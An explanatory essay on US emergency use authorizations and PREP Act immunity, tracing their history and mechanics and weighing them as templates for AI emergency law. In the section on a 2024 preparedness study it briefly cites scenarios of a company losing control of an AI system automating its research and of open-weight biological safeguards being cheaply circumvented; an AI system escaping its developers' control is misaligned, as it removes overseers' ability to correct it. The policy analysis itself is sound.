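# Emergency use authorization and PREP Act immunity as models for AI emergency law

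## Why medicine has emergency laws ready in advance, and what AI would need

In the United States, a company normally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medical products, before it can sell a new drug or vaccine. People who think the product injured them can sue the company, and often the doctor or pharmacist who gave it to them. Both rules are useful in ordinary times, but in an epidemic either one can delay a product that people need within weeks. Testing and review can take years, and a manufacturer that fears many lawsuits may refuse to ship the product at all.

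Congress dealt with the two obstacles separately. An emergency use authorization (EUA) is FDA permission to use an unapproved medical product, or an approved one in a new way, during a declared emergency. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 (PREP Act) lets the secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), the federal health department, grant immunity from lawsuits over emergency medical products. Both are standby regimes, legal powers that Congress enacted before an emergency and that stay unused until a stated condition is met.

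A similar design might suit AI, where a dangerous flaw in a widely used model could also require action within days. The analogy has one large weakness, which is that an AI developer, unlike a vaccine maker, often supplies both the hazard and the safeguard against it.

### The swine flu program of 1976

The lawsuit problem became acute in 1976, when the federal government planned to vaccinate the whole population against a strain of swine flu that officials feared could cause a pandemic. The vaccine's medical risks looked small, but the manufacturers' insurers could not estimate how many groundless suits the program might attract or how much they would cost to defend. According to *Legislation*, a National Academies Press book chapter on how the program got its law, the insurers eventually offered a plan under heavy pressure from Congress, but found nobody to underwrite losses above $12.5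 million per manufacturer. On July 30 they again refused cover on any terms. The manufacturers had produced 100 million doses but, lacking insurance, left them in bulk vats, and getting them to clinics would take weeks.

Congress had little sympathy for either industry and was about to go into recess, but a disease outbreak that turned out to be unrelated to influenza moved it to act. On August 1 the press began to report a deadly respiratory disease among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania, and for four days swine flu seemed a possible cause. Staff had drafted a bill over a weekend, but a House committee held it up once government laboratories ruled out swine flu on August 5. The Senate still passed its own version by voice vote on August 10, and the House then approved that version three to one, though its members had no copies of it. President Gerald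 Ford signed it on August 12.

The resulting statute, U.S. Congress' *National Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976* (1976), let injured people bring claims against the United States on any legal theory that would have worked against the manufacturer under local law. They could no longer sue the manufacturer, or the clinics and health workers who gave the vaccine free of charge. The government could afterwards recover its money from a participant whose negligence had caused the harm. Manufacturers also had to give up their profit on the swine flu vaccine. Congress stated in the text that the companies and health workers would not take part without this protection. It also described the procedure as a stopgap until it had developed "a permanent approach".

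*Apportioning Liability in Mass Inoculations* (2017) records that officials halted the inoculations on December 16, 1976. The feared pandemic never came. The episode is a good argument for having a law ready, since the program survived only because an unrelated outbreak frightened Congress at the right moment. It is also a decent argument for caution, because by late July the world had gone six months without a case of swine flu, and most specialists sensed that the odds of a pandemic were dropping every week. When Ford asked whether anything had changed since March, his health official Theodore Cooper told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown, which settled the question for Ford. A standing immunity law would have prevented the program's insurance crisis, but that crisis also gave Congress its best chance to reconsider whether the country needed the program.

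### From the anthrax letters to the PREP Act

The next push came from terrorism. Weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, someone sent anthrax through the US mail, and the national stockpile rushed antibiotics to the affected communities. *Never Forget, Always Prepare* (2026), a retrospective from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, links that period to a series of laws. A 2002 act gave the stockpile a statutory basis. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 strengthened the government's ability to develop and buy medical countermeasures, which are drugs, vaccines and devices that protect against such threats.

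The emergency use authorization, found in section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, came from the same wave of lawmaking. A drug against a rare weaponized disease may sit in a stockpile unapproved because too few people catch the disease in normal times for an ordinary trial. The authorization addresses this problem, which money alone does not solve.

Immunity came back in stages. A 2002 law protected the people who supplied and gave smallpox vaccine by treating them as federal Public Health Service employees in injury suits. Those employees can't be sued under state injury law for what they do on the job. The protection applied only once the health secretary issued a declaration, which took effect on January 24, 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service. This standby mechanism covered only one vaccine until the PREP Act extended it to pandemic flu and other public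 health countermeasures. The act is in Division C of an emergency spending law for the Department of Defense, enacted on December 30, 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Flu and Medical Biodefense Countermeasure Liability Limitation* (2008).

In 1976, an injured person could still sue the government. Under the PREP Act, the government is immune too, so the injured person has to turn to a compensation program, except in cases of willful misconduct (a narrow kind of intentional wrongdoing).

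### Three declarations that people often confuse

HHS used three separate legal acts for COVID, each under its own provision and with its own dates, though people talk about "the COVID emergency" as if it were a single act. The table draws on FDA's *FAQs* about what happens to EUAs when a public health emergency ends, and on HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024).

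| Legal act | What it makes possible | How long it lasts | Dates for COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health emergency (section 319, Public Health Service Act) | Grants, contracts and investigations of the disease | 90 days, renewable | Declared January 31, 2020; ended May 11, 2023 |
| EUA declaration (section 564, Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act) | FDA can issue EUAs | Generally until the health secretary terminates it | Underlying finding February 4, 2020; ends December 26, 2026 for devices and June 29, 2027 for drugs and biological products |
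| PREP Act declaration (section 319F-3, Public Health Service Act) | Immunity from lawsuits | Until the date in the declaration, which the secretary can extend | Issued March 10, 2020; extended to December 31, 2029 |

The end dates for the EUA declarations are recent. On June 29, 2026, the health secretary found that circumstances no longer justified emergency use of the products they covered. FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* page gives the date for drugs and biological products, and Rural Health Information Hub's *Emergency Use Authorization* (2026) gives it for tests, protective equipment and other devices.

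Each of the three can exist without the others. A section 319 emergency does not allow the FDA to authorize anything without a separate finding and declaration under section 564, as FDA's *Summary of Process for EUA Issuance* notes about the January 2020 emergency. The health secretary once had to declare a section 319 emergency before the FDA could issue an EUA, but Congress dropped that requirement in 2013. According to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Determinations to Support an Emergency Use Authorization*, a "significant potential" for an emergency is now enough, so the FDA can issue an EUA before the emergency occurs.

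An EUA declaration need not involve a disease. In July 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War, determined that a heightened risk of attacks on US forces, including attacks with ordinary firearms and explosives, posed an actual or potential military emergency. Based on that determination, *Declaration That Circumstances Exist Justifying an Authorization Pursuant to Section 564*, issued by the health secretary on August 31 (Kennedy, 2026), allowed emergency authorization of drugs to treat casualties' pain.

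The PREP Act declaration is just as independent. Its only purpose is to grant immunity, and ASPR's *Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act* page describes it as "not dependent on" other emergency declarations. When the section 319 emergency for COVID-19 ended in May 2023, HHS kept the immunity in force by finding that the disease still posed a credible risk of a future emergency. On the dates above, the immunity will outlast the final COVID-19 EUAs by two and a half years, which is possible because it also covers fully licensed vaccines.

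Separate legal triggers for permission and immunity would appeal to someone drafting an AI law, because an official could grant permission quickly without also granting immunity. The drawback is that immunity can last for years after most people think the emergency is over.

### A permission, an immunity and a prohibition

An AI emergency law could serve three purposes. This division is an inference from how the two medical laws work, since Congress wrote neither with AI in mind.

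A *permission* lets someone act before the usual checks are complete. For example, if a rule required developers to test and document every change to an AI model that hospitals use, an emergency permission would let a developer patch a dangerous flaw immediately and finish the testing later.

An *immunity* addresses the worry of being sued after acting. Suppose AI companies warn one another about an account that seems to be seeking help with a biological weapon, and all of them cut it off. The account turns out to belong to a vaccine researcher, who loses months of work and sues. An immunity would block that suit, and a fair one would probably give the researcher another way to get compensation.

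A *prohibition* stops an activity. An official might order a company to withdraw a model whose misuse filters have failed, or to return its users to an earlier version (a rollback). This is the least hypothetical of the three, since Anthropic had to suspend two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026.

An unapproved drug is off the market by default, so the FDA can remove one it has allowed under an EUA by revoking the authorization. The United States has no general approval requirement for AI models, so an official who wants a model withdrawn has no license to revoke and needs a separate power to order the withdrawal. Emergency permission also probably matters less for AI than for medicine, because there are fewer approvals for it to speed up.

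The developer's double role makes immunity the hardest of the three to copy. When Congress shielded vaccine makers, it was asking them to help with a danger they had not caused. If a developer releases a model that can help with cyberattacks and then rushes out a faulty filter, the harm comes partly from the filter and partly from the model. A loosely worded immunity for the filter could extend to the decision to release the model. It could also weaken the developer's reason to build good safeguards before release, since safeguards rushed out later would carry less legal risk.

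But the problem does not arise with everyone who might respond to an AI emergency. A security firm that patches other people's software, or a cloud provider that cuts off a stolen copy of a model, is much more like the vaccine maker, so protecting it is easier to justify.

### What a 2024 study of federal preparedness recommended

Two years before the suspension of the Claude models, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined how well the federal government could detect and respond to an AI emergency. They used scenario analysis, writing out plausible emergencies and asking at each stage what officials would know and could do. In one scenario, a company uses an AI system to automate its own research and loses control of it. In another, a foreign state steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. In the last, a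 company publishes a model's weights along with safeguards against biological weapons work, and within a few months someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards.

They found weaknesses at every stage. The executive order then in force required developers of certain powerful models to report safety test results, but a developer that noticed a dangerous capability outside a formal test had no duty to tell anyone. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to call, and a senior official might not see why an AI system that speeds up AI research is a security problem.

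Most of their ten recommendations concern information and organization. They wanted the government to interview employees of AI companies regularly, staff a hotline with AI specialists, place resident inspectors inside the companies as nuclear regulators do, and train more officials in the risks. They also proposed a new emergency unit modeled on the federal pandemic preparedness office, drills, a clearer division of duties among agencies, and coordination with other countries. The remaining two recommendations come closer to emergency law. One is to write response plans with "triggers", the findings or events that would activate them. The other is to secure model weights before models become dangerous, because nobody can take back weights that have spread.

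None of the ten is an emergency permission or an immunity. Wasil and colleagues come closest to a prohibition in their scenarios. They suggest that the government could bar the open release of some models' weights, and in the loss-of-control scenario they would have it halt development and secure the model within 48 hours. But they do not recommend a statute that would let an official order that halt. They also warn that officials may have only days or weeks to respond. In 1976, Congress took thirteen days to get from the insurers' final refusal to a signed law, even though the bill was drafted over a weekend and the president was pressing for it.

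## How an emergency use authorization is granted and withdrawn

Under a standing law, officials can act much faster than Congress did in 1976. On April 19, 2013, the health secretary found that H7N9, a strain of bird flu, had the potential to cause a public health emergency. Three days later, the FDA authorized a test for it, according to the agency's list of authorizations.

The power to make that decision comes from section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*. A cabinet secretary first makes a finding about a threat. The health secretary then issues a declaration, a company or government agency requests an authorization, and the FDA reviews the request and attaches conditions. The section also sets rules for ending the authorization.

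As a fictional example of these steps, suppose a company has developed Halvirin, a pill against Orrin fever, a viral disease that kills about half the people who catch it. The disease has been too rare for the company to run a proper trial in patients. Then the fever starts to spread in a country where many Americans live.

### The finding and the declaration

Any one of four findings can open the process.

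| Who makes the finding | What the official must find |
|---|---|
| Secretary of Homeland Security | A domestic emergency, or a significant potential for one, involving a heightened risk of attack with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent |
| Secretary of Defense | A military emergency, or a significant potential for one, involving a heightened risk that someone will attack US forces with such an agent, or with another agent that poses an imminently life-threatening and specific risk to them |
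| Health secretary | A public health emergency, or a significant potential for one, that involves such an agent or a disease it may cause, and that affects or could affect national security or US citizens living abroad |
| Secretary of Homeland Security | A "material threat" from such an agent, serious enough to affect national security or US citizens living abroad |

The 2003 version of this list covered only military emergencies. Congress added domestic and public health emergencies in 2004 and material threats in 2013. In 2017 it extended the military finding to other kinds of agent, so the finding now covers firearms and explosives. The FDA used the extended finding in July 2018 to authorize a freeze-dried plasma for wounded soldiers.

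Before 2013, only domestic and military findings could rest on a "significant potential" for an emergency. Congress then extended that wording to public health findings, and the health secretary has since used it quite broadly. In August 2025 he found a significant potential for an emergency involving New World screwworm, a parasite. That finding allowed emergency authorization of drugs to treat animals.

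After a finding, the health secretary must also declare that circumstances justify emergency authorizations before any can be granted, and must publish the declaration in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. In practice, a declaration covers a type of product. For COVID-19, a single finding supported four declarations, covering tests (February 4, 2020), respirators (March 2), other devices (March 24), and drugs and biological products (March 27). Each declaration can support many authorizations.

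The health secretary usually has no deadline for making a declaration and can choose not to make one. After a military finding, however, he has 45 calendar days to decide whether to make one. HHS's *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2026) dates the finding behind the recent declaration on battlefield pain drugs to July 15 and the declaration to August 31, 47 days later. HHS may still have met the deadline, because the 45 days apply to the decision, and the declaration only has to follow promptly.

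In the invented case, the health secretary finds that Orrin fever threatens Americans abroad and could become an emergency at home. That day, he declares that circumstances justify authorizing drugs against it for emergency use.

### Work done before the request

*Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), FDA's guidance on section 564, says the agency is prepared to issue an authorization "within hours or days", but only if it has already reviewed adequate information about the product. The guidance calls this earlier work "pre-EUA" activity. The practice is older than the 2013 amendments, since FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products* (2007) already covered what to do before an emergency.

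While a product is still in development, a company can send the FDA its data in a pre-EUA submission, discuss what evidence is missing, and draft the information sheets that doctors and patients would receive. The FDA prioritizes products partly by whether the government is likely to stockpile them. Its review of a pre-EUA submission doesn't mean it will authorize the product later. The FDA also warns companies in its guidance that pre-EUA work doesn't replace the clinical trials they need for full approval.

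In 2013, Congress added section 564B, which allows government agencies and those acting for them to ship and store an unapproved product in advance, provided that nobody uses it until the FDA permits its use.

The FDA can issue an authorization before an emergency, which is useful when patients would need a drug within hours of exposure, because health workers could start handing it out without waiting for another decision. The criteria are the same as during an emergency, but the FDA expects only fairly mature products to meet them in advance, except in the most catastrophic scenarios. It wants safety data and results from late-stage tests of whether the product works.

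A formal request normally waits for the health secretary's declaration. The FDA recommends that it cover:

- what the product is for, and which approved alternatives exist
- the evidence on safety and effectiveness, including the gaps
- where the company makes the product, how much it has on hand, and how quickly it could make more
- draft fact sheets for health workers and patients

Completing the paperwork takes an average of 85 hours per response, according to the guidance. In an unexpected emergency, the FDA will accept data in whatever form the company can supply, but missing data may slow the review or lead to a refusal. The FDA expects many requests to come from government bodies such as HHS and the Department of Defense, though companies can submit them too.

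Halvirin's maker opened a pre-EUA file two years before the outbreak. FDA staff asked for more data on liver damage, and the company supplied it. HHS has stored 50,000 courses of the drug. When the declaration comes, the company can send its formal request the next morning, and reviewers who already know the drug can focus on what the outbreak has changed.

Most of the speed comes from this preparation. If an AI emergency law copied only the final step, reviewers might have to study an unfamiliar safeguard during a crisis.

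### What the FDA must conclude

The health secretary has delegated the decision to the FDA commissioner. When circumstances allow, the commissioner first consults the head of ASPR (the HHS preparedness office) and the directors of the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The FDA can issue the authorization only if it reaches all four of these conclusions:

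1. The agent in the declaration can cause a serious or life-threatening disease or condition.
2. Given all the scientific evidence available, it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" in diagnosing, treating or preventing that disease or condition.
3. The product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
4. There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

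The wider military finding that Congress added in 2017 also requires the request to come from the Secretary of Defense.

The second criterion differs most from the standard for ordinary approval. To approve a new drug, the FDA normally needs "substantial evidence" that it works, from adequate and well-controlled studies that include trials in people. A controlled trial compares treated patients with similar patients who did not get the drug. Without that comparison, researchers may credit the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

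Section 564 lists the same kind of trial as evidence, but only "if available". The FDA can also rely on uncontrolled experience with patients, animal experiments and laboratory results. For some diagnostic tests it may accept laboratory data alone. The guidance describes "may be effective" as a standard that requires less evidence than approval does.

Suppose doctors abroad have given Halvirin to 40 patients with Orrin fever, and 10 have died. At the usual death rate, about 20 would have died. The doctors had no comparison group, and people who live long enough to reach a hospital may be more likely to survive with or without the drug, so the results would not satisfy the normal approval standard. But together with an experiment in which most treated monkeys survived and most untreated ones died, they could well make it reasonable to believe that Halvirin may be effective.

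Neither the statute nor the guidance gives a numerical threshold, and the FDA decides case by case. On a generous reading, almost any drug with promising laboratory results "may be effective", so the comparison of benefits and risks has to screen out many of the bad candidates. That comparison depends on who takes the drug. Say Halvirin seriously damages the liver in 1 of every 50 people. A patient with a 50% chance of dying would probably accept that risk, but the risk makes little sense for a healthy traveler who is unlikely to be exposed to the virus. So the FDA could authorize Halvirin for confirmed cases but not for prevention.

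Under the fourth criterion, an approved alternative blocks an authorization only if it is also adequate and available. The FDA may treat an approved drug as unavailable when supplies are too small to meet the need. It may treat one as inadequate if the virus could resist it, or if it comes only as a tablet and some patients cannot swallow tablets. A drug under an EUA doesn't count as an approved alternative, so the FDA can authorize several competing products at once.

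### The conditions attached to the permission

The authorization is a letter from the FDA that describes the product, the permitted use and the conditions. The law requires some of these conditions, and it requires fewer for a product already approved for another use. The table follows the FDA's breakdown.

| Condition | Unapproved product, such as Halvirin | New use of an approved product |
|---|---|---|
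| Fact sheets for health workers and recipients | Required | Required |
| Monitoring and reporting of adverse events (harms that may come from the product) | Required | Optional |
| Manufacturer's records, with access for the FDA | Required | Optional |
| Limits on who may distribute or give the product, and to whom | Optional | Optional |
| Collection of data on safety and effectiveness | Optional | Optional |
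| Limits on advertising | Optional | Optional |

Even the required conditions apply only as far as they are practicable in the emergency.

Fact sheets partly replace the informed consent that people give in a clinical trial. The law doesn't treat authorized emergency use as a clinical investigation, so the FDA's usual consent rules don't apply. Recipients should learn that the FDA has authorized only emergency use, what the main benefits and risks are, and how much about them is unknown. They should also learn about alternatives and their option to refuse. The president can waive that option for members of the armed forces in some circumstances.

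Halvirin's authorization might allow only hospitals to give the drug, and only to adults who have tested positive for Orrin fever. The hospitals would have to report serious liver problems, and the company would have to keep records of where it shipped each batch.

Collecting effectiveness data is optional, which seems a weakness. The FDA grants these authorizations on thin evidence, so it has a strong reason to find out whether the product works. It can make data collection a condition of authorization, and it encourages companies to design controlled trials that could run during the emergency, but the statute doesn't require either.

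The FDA can also waive or limit its manufacturing standards and prescription requirements in the same letter. A prescription waiver would let staff at a mass dispensing site give out pills without a doctor seeing each person.

The health secretary cannot use section 564 to force anyone to act on an authorization, such as by making a company produce or ship its drug. Halvirin's maker could decline to take part, but it would have to tell the FDA within a reasonable time because it is the only source of an unapproved product. An AI law built the same way could let developers install a safeguard sooner but couldn't force them to install it.

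Section 564 does not explicitly provide protection from lawsuits either; the PREP Act does. Section 564's effect on state law is less certain. The FDA believes that the terms of an EUA displace any state rule that adds different or further requirements, such as a state's own consent rules for unapproved drugs, because state law generally gives way when it obstructs the purpose of a federal law. In its guidance, the FDA acknowledges that this area is controversial and encourages states to ask their own lawyers whether they need to change their laws in advance.

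### Ending one authorization or all of them

The FDA can revise or revoke the authorization of a single product while the declaration stays in force. It may do so if the emergency circumstances no longer exist, if the product no longer meets the criteria, or if other circumstances make the change appropriate to protect public health or safety. Examples in the guidance include a bad factory inspection, reports of serious side effects, new evidence that the product doesn't work, and a request from the company.

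Suppose that six months into the outbreak, a controlled trial finds that 46% of patients on Halvirin died, compared with 47% of those who did not get it. The early results were probably due to chance differences in which patients reached the hospital. The FDA can now revoke Halvirin's authorization, and authorizations for other Orrin fever drugs will continue. Patients already taking Halvirin can continue if their doctor finds it necessary.

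The statute does not require the FDA to give notice before revoking an EUA. The agency must promptly publish a notice with its reasons, but it can do so after the revocation. On August 27, 2025, the FDA revoked the EUAs for three COVID-19 vaccines, the same day the health secretary announced marketing authorization of vaccines for people at higher risk. RAPS's *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines* (2025), a report from a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported the revocations from the FDA's web pages before HHS or the FDA had issued a statement. The formal notice appeared in the Federal Register (2025) on October 2, five weeks later.

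Terminating the declaration ends every authorization that depends on it. The health secretary must terminate it once he determines that the circumstances behind it no longer exist. He must also give enough advance notice for people to deal with leftover stock and for manufacturers to take back unapproved products if they want them. If the FDA fully approves a product for the same use, that product no longer needs an EUA.

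The law doesn't say how long this notice must be. When the health secretary ended the COVID-19 declarations in June 2026, he gave 180 days for devices and 12 months for drugs and biological products. The trade publication Respiratory Therapy reported that HHS wanted a managed transition and encouraged health workers and manufacturers to move to products with ordinary approval. The notice period is sensible for hospitals that still have stock, but the emergency permission for drugs will last a year after the secretary officially found that the reason for it had gone. If a product turned out to be dangerous during that year, the FDA could still revoke its authorization at once.

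A declaration can also last for many years. Until the 2013 amendments, it expired after one year unless the health secretary renewed it. FDA says in its guidance that it does not expect an authorization issued in advance of an emergency to remain in effect indefinitely. Yet the 2013 declaration for H7N9 still supports authorized tests, and in July 2024 the health secretary widened the finding behind it to cover influenza A viruses with pandemic potential in general.

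The FDA must periodically review each emergency use authorization, including the product's progress toward approval. If an authorization lasts more than a year, the FDA must also explain to the company in writing what is preventing approval and what each side should do about it. Neither requirement forces an authorization to end, and the FDA doesn't have to publish its explanation.

### Why courts have little say

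Section 564 describes actions under it as "committed to agency discretion". Federal law normally lets people harmed by an agency's decision ask a court to overturn it as unreasonable, but not when Congress has committed the decision to the agency's discretion. The clause covers actions by the health secretary, including those delegated to the FDA, and findings by the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security.

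If the FDA had refused to authorize Halvirin, the company would have had little chance of persuading a judge to reconsider the evidence. A patient who thought the FDA had authorized a useless drug would have had the same difficulty. Courts can generally still hear a claim that an agency violated the Constitution.

The argument for the clause is that a lawsuit could easily outlast the outbreak and that judges are badly placed to weigh incomplete medical data. Critics can reply that "may be effective" is a loose standard, so a great deal depends on the judgment and independence of the people who apply it. The duty to publish reasons helps a little, because outside scientists can object to them and Congress can question the officials responsible, but neither can make the FDA change its decision.

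## What emergency authorization achieved and where it went wrong

COVID-19 was the first emergency in which the FDA used section 564 on a very large scale. The agency had authorized three tests for H7N9 bird flu in the year from April 2013, according to its list. For COVID-19, it had authorized 163 diagnostic tests by July 31, 2020, according to a CLP Magazine report on an article by two FDA officials.

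Emergency authorization worked best for a vaccine that had already gone through a large trial. It worked badly for hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that turned out not to help COVID-19 patients. With tests, the FDA held laboratories back in February 2020, then made the opposite mistake in March by letting almost any company sell antibody tests.

### The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine

Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech asked for an authorization on November 20, 2020, and the FDA granted it on December 11. The companies had by then finished the main analysis of a trial in which 43,448 people received injections, half of them vaccine and half placebo. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (Polack, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reported 8 cases of COVID-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, counting only people who fell ill at least a week after their second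 dose and had no sign of earlier infection. Since the groups were almost the same size, the vaccine had prevented about 95% of the cases.

This was far more evidence than "may be effective" requires, and the FDA had asked for it. In June 2020, the agency told developers that it expected a vaccine to prevent at least half of cases. In October, it asked for a median of two months of follow-up after the last dose before authorizing one, because most harmful reactions to vaccines appear within about six weeks. A panel of outside experts debated Pfizer's data in public on December 10 and voted 17 to 4 in favor, with one abstention. The higher standard made sense for a product the government hoped to give to nearly every healthy adult.

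The FDA fully approved the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for people aged 16 and over on August 23, 2021. By then, more than half of the trial's participants had been followed for at least four months after their second dose, and the vaccine's estimated effectiveness had fallen to 91%.

These dates give a rough range for how much time emergency authorization saved. The FDA spent 21 days on the emergency request and 97 on the full application. If Pfizer had instead filed for full approval in November with the same data, and the FDA had taken the same 97 days, the vaccine would have arrived about two and a half months later. The actual gap between authorization and approval was more than eight months, partly because the full application included longer follow-up. Even a delay of two and a half months would have mattered a lot. By late February 2021, more than 40 million Americans had received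 at least one dose of this vaccine or of Moderna's, which the FDA authorized a week after Pfizer's. COVID-19 killed about 3,000 Americans a day that January.

But developing a vaccine often takes ten years or more, and this one took eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the authorization. Most of the difference came from elsewhere:

- **Earlier research.** Scientists had worked on messenger RNA vaccines for decades. Research on the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS had also shown which protein a vaccine should target and how to hold that protein in the right shape.
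- **Money.** Pfizer took no federal funds for development, but in July 2020 the government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for the first 100 million doses if the FDA cleared the vaccine. The German government supported BioNTech with up to €375 million.
- **Overlapping work.** Pfizer chose its final candidate in late July and started the large trial within days. It also manufactured doses before it knew whether the vaccine worked, which is normally a foolish risk.
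- **The epidemic itself.** Infection was so common that the trial reached 170 cases in under four months. In a quieter year, the same trial could have taken much longer.

Emergency authorization in December 2020 removed the last few months of delay. It would have been useless without the earlier work by other people that had already cut years from the process.

Authorization also made it harder to learn more from Pfizer's trial. Once the vaccine was available, it was hard to justify keeping volunteers on placebo, so Pfizer offered them the vaccine, and researchers gradually lost their comparison group. Safety monitoring partly made up for this. In April 2021, federal health agencies recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which was also under an EUA, after six women developed a rare and dangerous blood clot. About 6.8 million people had received that vaccine, and a trial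 of ordinary size would probably have missed such a rare harm. The agencies lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning, and the FDA sharply restricted the vaccine's use in May 2022.

### Laboratory tests in February 2020

On February 4, 2020, the day the declaration for COVID-19 tests took effect, the FDA authorized a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which began sending kits to state and local public health laboratories. Within days, many laboratories found they could not use it. One of the test's three components gave a signal even in clean water, so a laboratory could not tell whether a positive result was real.

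In normal times, a hospital or university laboratory could build its own test and use it on its own patients. The FDA claimed the power to regulate these "laboratory-developed tests" but usually chose not to enforce its rules. Under an emergency declaration, however, it expected the laboratories to get an EUA first. The declaration was meant to speed up testing, but it added a requirement for the laboratories best able to help.

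Getting authorization was slow. Laboratories needed virus samples to show that a test worked, and few had any. Virologists at the University of Washington, who had a working test in February, emailed their application to the FDA and then learned they also had to mail a copy on a disc. On February 24, the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked the FDA to let its members use their own tests. Two days later, the FDA let laboratories run the CDC test without its faulty component. On February 29, it let qualified laboratories start using tests they had validated themselves, provided they applied for an EUA within 15 business days.

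The faulty kit was the CDC's mistake, and a different law would not have prevented it. The need for an EUA made the mistake much more harmful, because for over three weeks almost nobody else could legally offer a test. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), which covers January to May 2020, also faulted the FDA for having too little contact with public health laboratories, which made the agency slow to realize how little testing those laboratories could do.

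South Korea passed a similar emergency authorization law after an outbreak of MERS in 2015. Its officials met with test makers in late January 2020, promised them quick decisions, and authorized a first commercial test on February 4, the same day the United States authorized the CDC's test. They authorized more that month, so South Korea never depended on a single kit. This suggests that the American failure came less from requiring authorization than from authorizing one test and waiting for it to work.

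Opening the market brought the FDA a record number of submissions, many of them poor and from developers who had never dealt with the agency, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA’s authorization process hindered COVID-19 tests in 2020*. The article puts the number of developers in the inspector general's analysis at 237. Reviewers had to work through applications for unusable products while good ones waited. MedTech Dive reported the inspector general's finding that the FDA had made "calculated decisions" to increase supply, which sometimes meant less accurate tests. The FDA accepted all of the inspector general's recommendations, including formal channels to the laboratory community and a national testing strategy.

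In 2020, Jeffrey Shuren ran the FDA's center for medical devices and Timothy Stenzel ran its office for diagnostics. In *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing* (2020), they argued that an EUA gets accurate tests to patients quickly at a time when false results can harm both patients and public health decisions. They also wanted the government to agree with other countries, before the next outbreak, on how to share patient samples as soon as a threat appears. With samples, many laboratories could probably have met the FDA's evidence requirements in days.

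Gibbs and Javitt (2021), in *A Test of the Emergency (Use Authorization) System*, point out that the FDA already had experience speeding up new tests in public health emergencies. That experience came from outbreaks that needed only a handful of tests and did not affect most American hospitals. The FDA's requirement for advance review of laboratory-developed tests held laboratories up for most of February 2020, and its legal authority to impose that requirement was unsettled. In August 2020, HHS announced that the FDA could not require this review without first making a formal rule, a position HHS reversed in November 2021.

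### Antibody tests from March to May 2020

An antibody test looks for signs of a past infection. It's a poor way to find out whether someone is infectious now, so errors seemed less dangerous than in a diagnostic test. On March 16, 2020, soon after the February criticism, the FDA let companies sell antibody tests without an EUA. A company had to check its own test, notify the FDA, and state on the label that the agency had not reviewed it.

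The policy brought in tests quickly, and many of them were bad. *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps* (Oakes, 2021) lists falsified data and false marketing claims among the results. People also used the tests for purposes that the FDA had not foreseen. According to MedTech Dive, Shuren and Stenzel later wrote that government officials had added to the influx of tests by promoting antibody testing as a way to reopen the economy. Wrong results matter a great deal when a positive result is taken to mean that a person can safely go back to work.

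Even a fairly good test could mislead. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of previously infected people who test positive, and its *specificity* is the share of never-infected people who test negative. Suppose that 50 people in a town of 1,000 have had the virus, and that everyone takes a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Of the 50, 45 will test positive, but so will 5% of the other 950, or about 48 people. So slightly more than half of the positive results are wrong. If the specificity is only 85%, the test gives about 143 false positives, and about three out of four people who test positive have never had the virus.

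On May 4, seven weeks after the loose policy began, the FDA tightened it. Commercial manufacturers now had to submit an EUA request with their data within 10 business days of notifying the agency, according to the American Medical Association's *What you should know on FDA's new SARS-CoV-2 antibody test rules*. The FDA also recommended a minimum sensitivity of 90% and a minimum specificity of 95%. Laboratories that had developed their own antibody tests could still offer them without an EUA.

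Shah and Shuren, in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, presented the revision as part of continually balancing risks and benefits. But nine months later, in February 2021, Shuren and Stenzel called the March policy "flawed" and concluded that the FDA should authorize antibody tests before they reach the market. CNN's *FDA moved too fast to authorize coronavirus antibody tests* (2021) reported their promise that the FDA would not repeat that policy and their advice that agencies prepare in advance to develop tests quickly.

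The FDA had good reasons for its March decision, given what had just happened with diagnostic tests, but the case for checking tests first was much stronger than it had been in February. The country had almost no working diagnostic tests in February, and experienced laboratories were asking for permission to run their own. The March decision covered antibody tests, which nobody urgently needed for their medical care, and gave the new freedom to any company that could fill in a notification. Waiting would therefore have done less harm, and the applicants were less reliable.

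### Hydroxychloroquine from March to June 2020

Hydroxychloroquine already had FDA approval for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, so doctors could legally prescribe it for COVID-19. The emergency authorization of March 28, 2020 only let the government distribute hydroxychloroquine and a related drug, chloroquine, from the national stockpile to hospitals, for adults and larger teenagers who could not join a clinical trial. The manufacturer Sandoz had just donated 30 million doses of hydroxychloroquine.

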